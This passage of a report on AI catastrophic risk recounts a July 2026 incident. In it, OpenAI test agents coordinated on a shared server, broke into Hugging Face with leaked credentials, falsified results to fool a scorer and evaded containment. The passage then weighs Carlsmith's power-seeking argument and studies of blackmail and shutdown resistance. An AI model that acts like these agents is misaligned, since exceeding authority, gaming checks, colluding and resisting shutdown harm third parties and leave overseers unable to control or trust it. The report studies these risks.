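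Many of the tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents that had no legitimate solution tended to look for another way to pass, and they were more likely to do so the longer OpenAI let them run.

On July 8, one agent began leaving messages for others on a shared internal server. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They gave each other assignments, set up mailboxes and agreed on ways to claim or veto tasks. Near the end, they started signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally posed as another. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances on the test, because the results would help the others.

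On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that people had left on the public internet. Early the next morning, the same agent made one of the company's servers return private data. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part.

OpenAI says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think that most were instead looking for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had an AI model label the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help the other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully,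 and an agent's written reasoning may not fully explain its behaviour.

The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to generate a correct answer to any task. They did not rely on this method, since they had read a research paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would check how they got the answer. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by using it.

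Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and a few wrote that it was unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to a dataset. None alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering it.

### Who noticed, and what it cost

| Date in 2026 | Event |
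|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| July 5 to 7 | OpenAI takes the compromised server offline, replaces it and resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
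| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and begins containment |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the experimental model |

Hugging Face, whose monitoring system uses AI to sort through security data, was the first to notice the attack. It then had AI agents reconstruct the attack from its logs. According to *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the attackers spent about two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure, and investigators recovered about 17,600 of their actions.

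OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later was about other agents, which were attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that some matched those its attacker had used.

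Containment took longer than the attack. The first containment measures came on July 20, twelve days after the agents returned to the internet on July 8. OpenAI reported that all workloads of the experimental model's family were shut down by July 23, but it then found one more version running and shut it down on July 29, three weeks after the agents' return.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, copied four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also used somebody's account at another service and broke into a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Many other developers build on those files, so malicious changes could have spread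 the harm much further.

### Was it a loss of control?

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as occurring only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it.

The July attack meets at most the first half of this definition. The agents did things on others' machines that OpenAI had not authorised and did not know about. The attack does not meet the second half, because OpenAI could have ended the agents' runs at any time and did so once it understood what was happening. In the looser sense, which leaves open whether anyone can regain control, the attack was a loss of control that lasted about twelve days.

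People often use "loss of control" to describe an agent that exceeds its authority, an agent that nobody can stop for a time, and an agent that nobody can ever bring back under control. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

In the attack, the agents clearly exceeded their authority. Their instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw against one target, and their reasoning shows that they understood this.

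The attack is a weaker example of agents that nobody could stop. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI tried to contain its agents by replacing the compromised server and blocking the routes they had used, but they were back on the internet about two days later. On July 19, agents running a different experimental model used material left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access to that server. Both were failures of containment, but OpenAI never tried and failed to shut the agents down. In June, its staff had looked at a suspicious test and decided to let it run. The agents kept going mainly because nobody with the authority to stop them had realised how serious the situation was.

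The attack provides no example of an irreversible loss of control. It does help to show what one would take.

### What an irreversible loss would have needed

**Persistence outside the developer's machines.** The agents left a program running on Hugging Face's machines that fetched new instructions every few seconds, but it depended on models still running on OpenAI's computers to write those instructions. This dependence became visible early on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment and activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply. The agents that stopped included all 11 that the investigators' AI tools had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents a day after activity dropped.

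To survive a shutdown at OpenAI, an agent would have had to copy its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run them somewhere else. In *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, Black, Stickland, Pencharz and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested the skills this would require. They gave models 20 families of tasks, which covered obtaining weights, getting computers and money, installing copies and keeping them running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts has about a 52% chance (1 − 0.93^10) of succeeding at least once in ten.

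The models could rent computers from cloud providers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. In December 2025, the institute reported that two newer models had scored above 60% on its self-replication tests, but it thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. The tests mostly measure separate skills in simulated settings, so an agent that can do each step may still fail at the whole sequence. They also predate the models in the July attack, which broke into a real company's defended systems, so the 2025 results probably understate what current models can do. The attack doesn't show whether current models can replicate themselves outside a simulation, because the agents were trying to pass a test, not to copy themselves.

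The agents had few independent resources, because almost everything they used belonged to someone who could take it away. OpenAI supplied their computing power and set each agent's budget. Outside OpenAI, they depended on other people's accounts, a customer's program on Modal and free public web services. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, some agents noted that access had failed and waited for it to return. Some agents tried to open their own Hugging Face accounts, but OpenAI has seen no case in which one succeeded.

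An agent with a steady income and computers rented under a false identity would be much harder to cut off. It would also need a lot of hardware, since the largest models run on expensive specialised chips. The agents did gain access to part of OpenAI's own cloud environment on July 19. This is perhaps the most worrying detail on this point, because a developer of large models has the right kind of hardware and would unknowingly pay for the agents' use of it.

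**Concealment.** The agents put considerable effort into falsifying the records of their own actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records the investigators read contain falsified results. All the cases the investigators noticed were small and obvious tests. The agents were nearly always trying to deceive the automatic scorer. They rarely tried to deceive people, and in one of the clearest examples, an agent submitted a harmful code change to Hugging Face under an innocent description.

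Successful concealment would not show up in this evidence. The investigators also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. Their inquiry covered events only through July 13, before the agents gained their deepest access to OpenAI's systems, and did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. But the agents didn't need to hide from people to go undetected by OpenAI for so long. They discussed their plans openly in reasoning that OpenAI recorded but was not then monitoring for this kind of test.

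Hugging Face, Modal and OpenAI could each cut the agents off from something they needed. An irreversible loss of control would require all such responses, including any by governments and internet providers, to fail and keep failing. If, for illustration, three organisations each had a 10% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all three would fail once in a thousand cases. If one weakness could disable them all, the figure could be as high as one in ten.

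The July attack offers some evidence that defenders can act independently, because Hugging Face detected it with its own tools while OpenAI was still unaware of it. It also offers some evidence of a shared weakness, because both Hugging Face and the outside investigators relied on AI agents to work out what other AI agents had done. Nobody could have read that much material by hand in the time available. If the models that defenders depend on were unreliable or worked against them, several responses could fail together.

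### A warning, or a demonstration that repair works

Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view in Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Considerable evidence supports her view. OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. When the company reviewed the experimental model's training, it found that the model had probed forbidden systems more often as one training run went on, because it was rewarded for tasks it completed that way. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had also risen sharply. OpenAI had therefore taught the model this behaviour by accident, and the behaviour did not require the desire for power that some researchers expect in more capable systems. Other developers have similar problems, and The Decoder reports that METR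 has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies.

Several facts support a more reassuring reading of the attack. Hugging Face detected the intruders, closed their way in, removed their foothold and rebuilt the affected machines, SecurityBrief UK reported. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. The conditions were also unusual, with impossible tasks, very long runs and safeguards turned off. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could make such attacks more than 100 times rarer in the same test.

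Both readings seem right about part of the evidence. The attack shows that a company can detect and repair this kind of damage, at least when the agents are not trying to do lasting harm. But OpenAI missed signs for almost two months, so we can't assume that a developer will notice what its own agents are doing. Hugging Face was also somewhat lucky, because the attack had already lost its coordinators for reasons nobody has explained. The attack makes the early steps toward worse outcomes more plausible, because it showed that agents can escape, cooperate and break into other systems without instructions. It is much weaker evidence about whether an escape could become permanent.

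The two sides would learn most from seeing whether detection improves faster than the agents' ability to avoid it. OpenAI stopped work on the experimental model and its derivatives on July 25, and made any restart subject to new limits and monitoring. It now aims to have automated monitors read its models' reasoning whenever the models have access to tools. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the company ran that test itself, on a past case in which the agents wrote down their intentions plainly. It would be harder to catch agents that had learned not to write down their intentions.

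### The five questions

1. **How many died?** Nobody.
2. **How far did the harm reach?** It reached OpenAI's research systems, part of Hugging Face and a few accounts and programs elsewhere. The rest of the world carried on as usual and could help.
3. **How long did it last?** The agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI needed until July 29 to shut down the last version of the model it had found.
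4. **Could the victims recover?** Yes. They rebuilt machines and replaced credentials. Any private data that leaked can't become secret again, but that loss is tiny on the scale that matters here, even though it is permanent.
5. **Who held control afterwards?** People did. OpenAI had locked away the model, and Hugging Face was running its own systems again.

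## The argument that misaligned AI could take control from humanity

OpenAI's staff could shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 once they understood what was happening, but some researchers think that future AI systems could take control irreversibly. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues in detail that AI systems with goals their developers did not intend might seek power over people, and might gain so much of it that humanity permanently lost its influence over the future. He put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% when he first made the argument public in April 2021, and has since raised his estimate.

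### Why an AI system might seek power

The argument needs two ideas, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with any final goal. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system programmed to lose at chess. More intelligence will make the system better at losing, but won't lead it to conclude that it ought to win. Similarly, a very intelligent system could understand exactly what people mean by "good" without pursuing it.

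The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Carlsmith credits the philosopher David Chalmers with the point that intelligence and particular goals might still tend to go together in practice. The thesis therefore removes one reason to assume that AI systems will have good goals, but it doesn't show that they will have bad ones. The reason to worry about their actual goals is the way the systems are developed. Developers currently search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or fully understanding the goals that produce that behaviour.

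Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals have reasons to seek the same few things, because those things are useful for almost any purpose. Bostrom's list, which builds on work by Stephen Omohundro, includes survival, protection of the system's goals from change, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For example, a system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it places no value on its own existence.

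Some harmful goals would not lead an AI system to seek power. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a fault in its goals, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. The fault could do serious harm, but it would not threaten humanity's future. The system would be far more dangerous if it also broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted the engineers who came to disconnect it from the grid.

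An OpenAI experiment illustrates how AI agents can learn to seek resources without anyone asking them to. Two teams of agents played hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of the objects. The hiders locked away ramps they had no direct use for, so that the seekers couldn't climb over the walls. The designers weren't trying to discourage this behavior, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it would be to prevent.

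A common objection is that people are intelligent and most don't try to take over the world. Carlsmith replies that this depends on their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the effort is enormous and the chance of success is small, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. People are also constrained by laws, their own morals, and other people of roughly equal ability. An AI system might have much easier opportunities to take power and none of these constraints.

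### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, business strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They understand the world well enough to work out what gaining power over people would achieve. Such a system does not have to be better than people at everything, and a large organisation with good technology might still outperform it.

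He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build these systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
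| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one caused by a system somebody built out of curiosity.

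The third premise is weaker than the claim that nobody can give an AI system exactly the right goals. Carlsmith counts a system as safe enough if it never seeks power in the situations it actually encounters, even if it would have done so in others. He thinks that training a system strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems. But a system could pretend to be safer than it is. Companies could also misjudge the safety of a profitable system, or knowingly release a risky one because a competitor was about to do the same.

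The fourth premise is about an ordinary catastrophe. A trillion dollars in damage is ten times the financial threshold in the Delphi study, but Carlsmith equates it to only about six Hurricane Katrinas, and he expects smaller accidents to alert people first. The fifth premise requires damage on that scale to escalate until humanity permanently loses its influence. Carlsmith calls this a very big difference, and he assigns a 60% chance that the world would stop short of permanent loss.

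In May 2022, Carlsmith wrote that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he didn't publish new figures for the premises. Several different changes could raise the total to about that level. It would be 9.9% if the first two premises were certain, or 10.3% if the fifth went from 40% to 80%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the probability that AI will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits. That figure isn't calculated from the six premises or limited to 2070.

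Halving the probability of any one premise halves the total, so a reader who accepts nearly all of the argument can still end up with a low number. Becoming certain of a premise raises the total more if its probability started low. Certainty about the sixth premise would raise the total from 5.1% to only 5.4%, while certainty about the third would raise it to 12.8%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

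People who reviewed the argument disagreed even more. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the third premise a probability of 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%, which brought his overall probability down to 0.00002%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who expected advanced AI by about 2030, put the overall probability at 65%. These estimates vary so widely that the individual premises are more informative than the overall probability, because readers can at least see from them what the disagreement is about.

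The first two premises seem better supported now than they did in 2021. AI agents have broken into a real company's defended systems, and OpenAI has rated one of its models "Critical" for cybersecurity. Neither fact proves that any system meets Carlsmith's full definition. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether developers can make such systems safe, and whether people could stop the systems if developers failed.

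### The stronger claim of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, make a much stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They believe, as quoted in Lawfare, that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they consider loss of control the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

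Yudkowsky and Soares's claim can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5%, because it assumes that someone has already built the system. That assumption removes most of the uncertainty in his first two premises. The product of his other four is 9.9%, still far from the book's near-certainty. The two arguments are also about different systems. Carlsmith's might be better than people at only a few important tasks, while Yudkowsky and Soares mean a machine that surpasses humanity in general. Someone could consistently assign 10% to catastrophe from the weaker systems and a much higher probability to catastrophe from a superintelligence.

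Soares had already assigned his own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises in 2021, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The last column below shows what Carlsmith's total would be if he changed only that premise's probability to Soares's.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Total after one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 65% | 85% | 6.7% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 6.4% |
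| 3. Safety much harder | 40% | 90% | 11.6% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 95% | 7.5% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 12.2% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 5.4% |

Soares's numbers multiply to about 69%, although he called them quick guesses and thought the true figure was higher. He and Carlsmith differ most on the third and fifth premises. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's numbers for those two, his estimate would rise to about 27%.

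On the third premise, Soares thinks the technical problem only has to be too hard to solve in the time between the first sufficiently capable system and the first reckless deployment, which he expects to be short. As an example of the difficulty, natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, but they invented condoms. Carlsmith replies that developers, unlike evolution, can look for such failures and train against them. He also expects them to have years of experience with gradually improving systems, and to deploy those systems in limited settings first.

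Soares and Carlsmith disagree over the fifth premise partly about how quickly AI will become more capable. Soares thinks that few systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars' worth of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone. He compares this to work that is useless when a million six-year-olds do it but may become valuable when the workers are a little older. If AI systems pass through that range quickly, there may never be a large accident for people to learn from. Carlsmith finds this plausible enough that he considered raising his estimate, but he points out that even inventions that seem to appear all at once usually improve gradually, as aeroplanes did after first flying only a few hundred feet.

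They also disagree about what people would do after a large accident. Soares calls COVID-19 a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and predicts that governments still won't ban the riskiest research on viruses. Carlsmith answers that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, both much smaller disasters, turned many people against nuclear power. He imagines an AI system that kills 50 million people before the world stops it by shutting down the internet, and expects research bans and even threats of war against countries that build large computing centres. The reaction would probably depend on how clearly people could trace the harm to AI and how much money they were making from AI.

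### Would the loss of control be permanent?

Carlsmith's fifth premise covers both a takeover and its permanence, but he doesn't say how much of his 40% depends on each. The main reason to expect permanence is again instrumental convergence. A system with long-term goals would have reasons to keep its power and to prevent anyone from changing its goals. It might make so many copies of itself that people couldn't remove them all without destroying every computer. Copying itself could also let it hold power for longer than a human dictator, who eventually dies. It could also wait, behaving well for years after its release until a bid for power was worth the risk.

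There are also reasons to doubt this argument. The world's infrastructure is built around human needs, and AI systems depend on chips from factories that cost billions of dollars. Several powerful AI systems might compete with one another, and some might side with humans. A system's goals might be short-term or limited to one area. Humans might also compromise and share power with AI systems, although Carlsmith thinks the situation would already be dire by then and doubts the arrangement would last.

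It would be hard for AI to keep control permanently if people were still alive. Suppose humans had a 1% chance of regaining control in each century. The chance that AI was still in control would be about 90% after a thousand years, but only about 37% after ten thousand. For a takeover to last indefinitely, the chance of humans regaining control must keep shrinking. That could happen if the AI's technology improved while people lost their skills and weapons, but this claim needs its own argument.

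Human extinction would remove that difficulty, which is one reason it matters whether a takeover would involve killing. Carlsmith doesn't think it would have to. A system could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling goods and services. Developers might also succeed in training a system never to harm people directly but fail to remove its other ways of seeking power.

An AI system could kill people without hating them. It might do so because they were competing with it for resources or trying to shut it down, or it might destroy the food, water or air they depend on because its goals gave it no reason to preserve them. Soares suggests that a system indifferent to people might design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. No one has built anything like this, and how an AI system could physically kill everyone is a separate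 question from whether it would seek power. A system that still relied on human workers would have a strong reason to keep them alive, at least until robots could replace them.

A takeover without mass killing is possible, but it is harder to show that it would be permanent. AI would need the physical means to reach every person to cause extinction, which would certainly make the takeover permanent. Evidence that humanity would lose control is therefore not enough to establish Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger claim that everyone would die.

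Carlsmith's sixth premise is that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He gives it 95%, but in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) he reports a median of only 40% among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Using their figure would lower his total from 5.1% to 2.2%. Disempowerment might be less bad if the AI systems in charge were conscious and had good lives, or if their goals were only slightly wrong. Some people also expect all sufficiently intelligent beings to come to value the same things.

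Carlsmith sees little reason to think this last kind of agreement would arise because some goals are simply right, and he notes that intelligent humans have committed many atrocities. He leaves open that sharing power with AI systems may ultimately be right, but he objects to having it forced on humanity by accident. That seems a good reason to call an unchosen loss of control a serious wrong, but whether it destroys most of the future's value depends on what the systems do next and on what one thinks makes a future valuable. A 95% probability seems rather high for a question on which reasonable people disagree so much.

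### Does multiplying the premises give the right answer?

Soares argues that Carlsmith's method produces numbers that are too low. If someone splits an argument into six steps and gives each a cautious 50% probability, the result is about 1.6%. With three steps, it is 12.5%, so the number of steps can influence the answer more than the evidence does.

The problem is worst when one underlying cause affects several steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments are bad at responding to AI accidents. If they are, a major accident and a failure to contain it each have a 90% chance. If they are not, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has an overall probability of 50%, and multiplying the two gives 25%. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 41%. Multiplication works if the second number is conditional on the first, but that number would have to be 82%, and people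 may not raise their estimates that far. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to about 44%, well below his overall figure of 65%, though part of that gap may come from scenarios the premises leave out.

Splitting an argument into steps can also make the risk look too high, if the steps treat conditions that would help humanity survive as necessary for survival. Soares offers an example in which humanity needs three things to survive until 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research community. Multiplying their probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival. But Carlsmith points out that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. For instance, researchers might solve an easy technical problem in ten years.

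Carlsmith's general answer is that some claims really do have many parts. The claim that you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, should have a very low probability, and describing it as a single event wouldn't make it more likely. He thinks his argument has at least three separate parts: that people build advanced AI, that making it safe is difficult, and that they fail to make it safe. His own three-step version also gives about 5%, so the number of steps alone doesn't explain his low figure. But he produced the shorter version after the longer one and tried to keep them consistent, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the figure is right.

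He also acknowledges that his estimate might be biased upward, because detailed pictures of the future usually turn out to be wrong and most of the people he discusses AI with are worried about it. His 5% is best read as one person's judgement. It would be more useful if people with different views could name observations, such as how well safety training holds up in more capable systems, that would change their confidence in particular premises.

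### Do AI systems have goals in the relevant sense?

The argument assumes that an AI system pursues its goals consistently enough for us to predict what it will do in new situations. Current systems often don't seem that consistent. A model can act like a determined schemer in one conversation and a helpful assistant in the next, depending on the wording of the request.

Carlsmith names this objection as one of the points where the argument is most likely to mislead. A system might plan well within a narrow task without ever considering plans to gain power, because training has taught it not to. Squirrels store nuts for the winter, but they wouldn't necessarily take other steps that might help them survive it. A program that plays the computer game StarCraft very well doesn't apply its strategies to the outside world. The researcher Ben Garfinkel suggested to Carlsmith that people, similarly,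 rarely consider plans that involve murder. Carlsmith thinks the comparison has limits, because murder seldom serves people's goals, whereas gaining power often would serve the system's.

Soares doubts that very capable systems could stay so limited. He argues that the world is so detailed that a system can design a working machine only by concentrating on the questions that matter to the machine's purpose, which is already a form of planning towards a goal. He compares asking for a workable plan from a system that doesn't think about consequences to asking for an accurate picture of a maze from somebody who has never looked at it. He agrees, however, that if somebody found a way to do difficult engineering with such narrow systems, it would be the best hope available.

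The objection is a reason to think a system is less likely to pursue one hidden goal for years, as the most dramatic scenarios require. It applies less to shorter episodes such as the July 2026 attack, in which the agents were only trying to pass a test. A system could do damage without lasting goals, but it would probably need them to take control from humanity and keep it.

### Intelligence, power and slow adoption

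Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. If "superintelligent" means able to get one's way in almost any situation, a superintelligence with hostile goals will win by definition, but it doesn't follow that anybody will build one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for that separately. According to Lawfare, they say that companies could use AI to automate AI research, and that nothing in physics requires machines to remain less intelligent than people. These are reasons to think superintelligence is possible, but they don't show how much power a given amount of intelligence would bring.

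The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this objection in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. Inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them are separate stages, and adoption depends on how fast organisations, laws and habits can change. The essay also distinguishes intelligence from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. People decide how much power to give a system, and they usually want it to prove itself on less important tasks before trusting it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

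Carlsmith agrees with much of this. He says that to turn its abilities into large-scale power, a system would need resources such as money, computers, secrecy, human helpers and control over factories, and that acquiring them would be far from trivial. Scientific progress needs laboratories and experiments, which take time and are hard to hide. He also expects long delays before armies and other cautious institutions rely on AI, as happened with self-driving cars.

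Soares and Carlsmith give the two main replies. Soares argues that a sufficiently capable system wouldn't have to wait for society to adopt it, because it could get money anonymously and hire people to do physical work with only an internet connection. The July 2026 attack supports a limited version of this, since most of the agents were copies of an unreleased model and slow adoption by hospitals and banks did nothing to restrain them. Carlsmith replies that if careful testing makes a company slower than its rivals, the least careful companies may set the pace.

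Slow adoption weakens the argument, mainly at the fifth premise. It gives people more time to notice failures and keeps important physical systems under human control for longer. It would protect least against a system that could do its damage from inside a developer's computers, and this protection would shrink as companies automated more of the world's infrastructure.

### What experiments on deception and power-seeking show

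Researchers have tested whether existing models will deceive people or resist being shut down when they have a reason to. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study published by Anthropic, gave 16 models the job of handling email at fictional companies. In one test, a model read that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

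These percentages don't measure how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and they knew of no case of such behaviour in real deployments at the time. A model may also recognise that a story is contrived and act out the ending that seems expected. That explanation is less reassuring given that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test.

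In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them that a program would shut down their computer before they had finished. Some models disabled the program. With the worst combination of model and instructions, this happened in 97% of runs. This looks like the self-preservation that instrumental convergence predicts, but confusion about which instruction mattered more may partly explain it. In 2025, the Google DeepMind researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda repeated an earlier version of the test and found that the resistance disappeared when they told the models clearly that the shutdown took priority.

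Training can greatly reduce deception. In the 2025 study *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against secretly withholding or distorting information. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of such covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. At 0.4%, a million comparable tasks would still produce about 4,000 covert actions, though most would probably be minor.

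The trained models also became more likely to recognise that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition made them behave better. The true improvement may therefore be smaller than measured. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists a system's awareness of whether it is in training or in use as one of the preconditions for the larger danger. A system that can tell the difference could behave well only while somebody is checking.

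This evidence mainly concerns Carlsmith's third premise. It shows that models can deceive people and resist shutdown without anyone asking them to, and that training can make such behaviour much rarer without eliminating it. The models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. The July 2026 attack is more recent and was not part of a staged story, but it also involved a short-term goal.

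The experiments provide almost no evidence on the fifth premise. A test in a simulated office ends when the deception succeeds, but in the real world the AI would then face a long contest with companies, governments and other AI systems. The results also can't establish how a future system would behave. A model that never misbehaves in 1,000 independent tests could still have a true misbehavior rate as high as about 0.3%, even assuming it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. If a model does misbehave, a more capable one might be better at hiding its aims, or it might be better at understanding what people want.

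### The five questions

These answers are for the scenario in which all six of Carlsmith's premises are true.

1. **How many die?** Anywhere from very few people to everyone. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require mass killing, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect human extinction.
2. **How far does the harm reach?** It reaches the whole world, because the fifth premise requires nearly all of humanity to lose power. A system that people confined to one country or industry wouldn't meet it.
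3. **How long does it last?** Forever, by definition. The reasons to expect this are plausible, but no experiment has tested them.
4. **Can the survivors recover?** No, if the premises hold. Even if people were healthy and had plenty to eat, they could not regain their influence over the future.
5. **Who holds control afterwards?** One or more AI systems, pursuing goals that nobody chose for them.

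## Could AI kill everyone? RAND's test of three means

An AI takeover would certainly be permanent if nobody survived it, so it matters whether AI could physically kill everyone. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon studied this question at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. Their paper, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), examines nuclear war, engineered pandemics and very potent greenhouse gases. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but they could not rule it out with pandemics. They concluded that the gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, but they were unsure how AI would help bring that about.

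### How the study worked

The team started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to refute it. Vermeer, the lead author, summarised the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues suspected that humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to wipe out. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, leaving aside whether it would want to and any catastrophe short of extinction.

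Three failed scenarios can't prove a hypothesis like this, because an AI might use a fourth method, though one convincing scenario would refute it. The study describes what an attacker would have to achieve but doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to achieve it. Forecasters often put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%, but Vermeer's team doubted that such numbers help anyone make policy.

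### Nuclear war, pandemics and greenhouse gases

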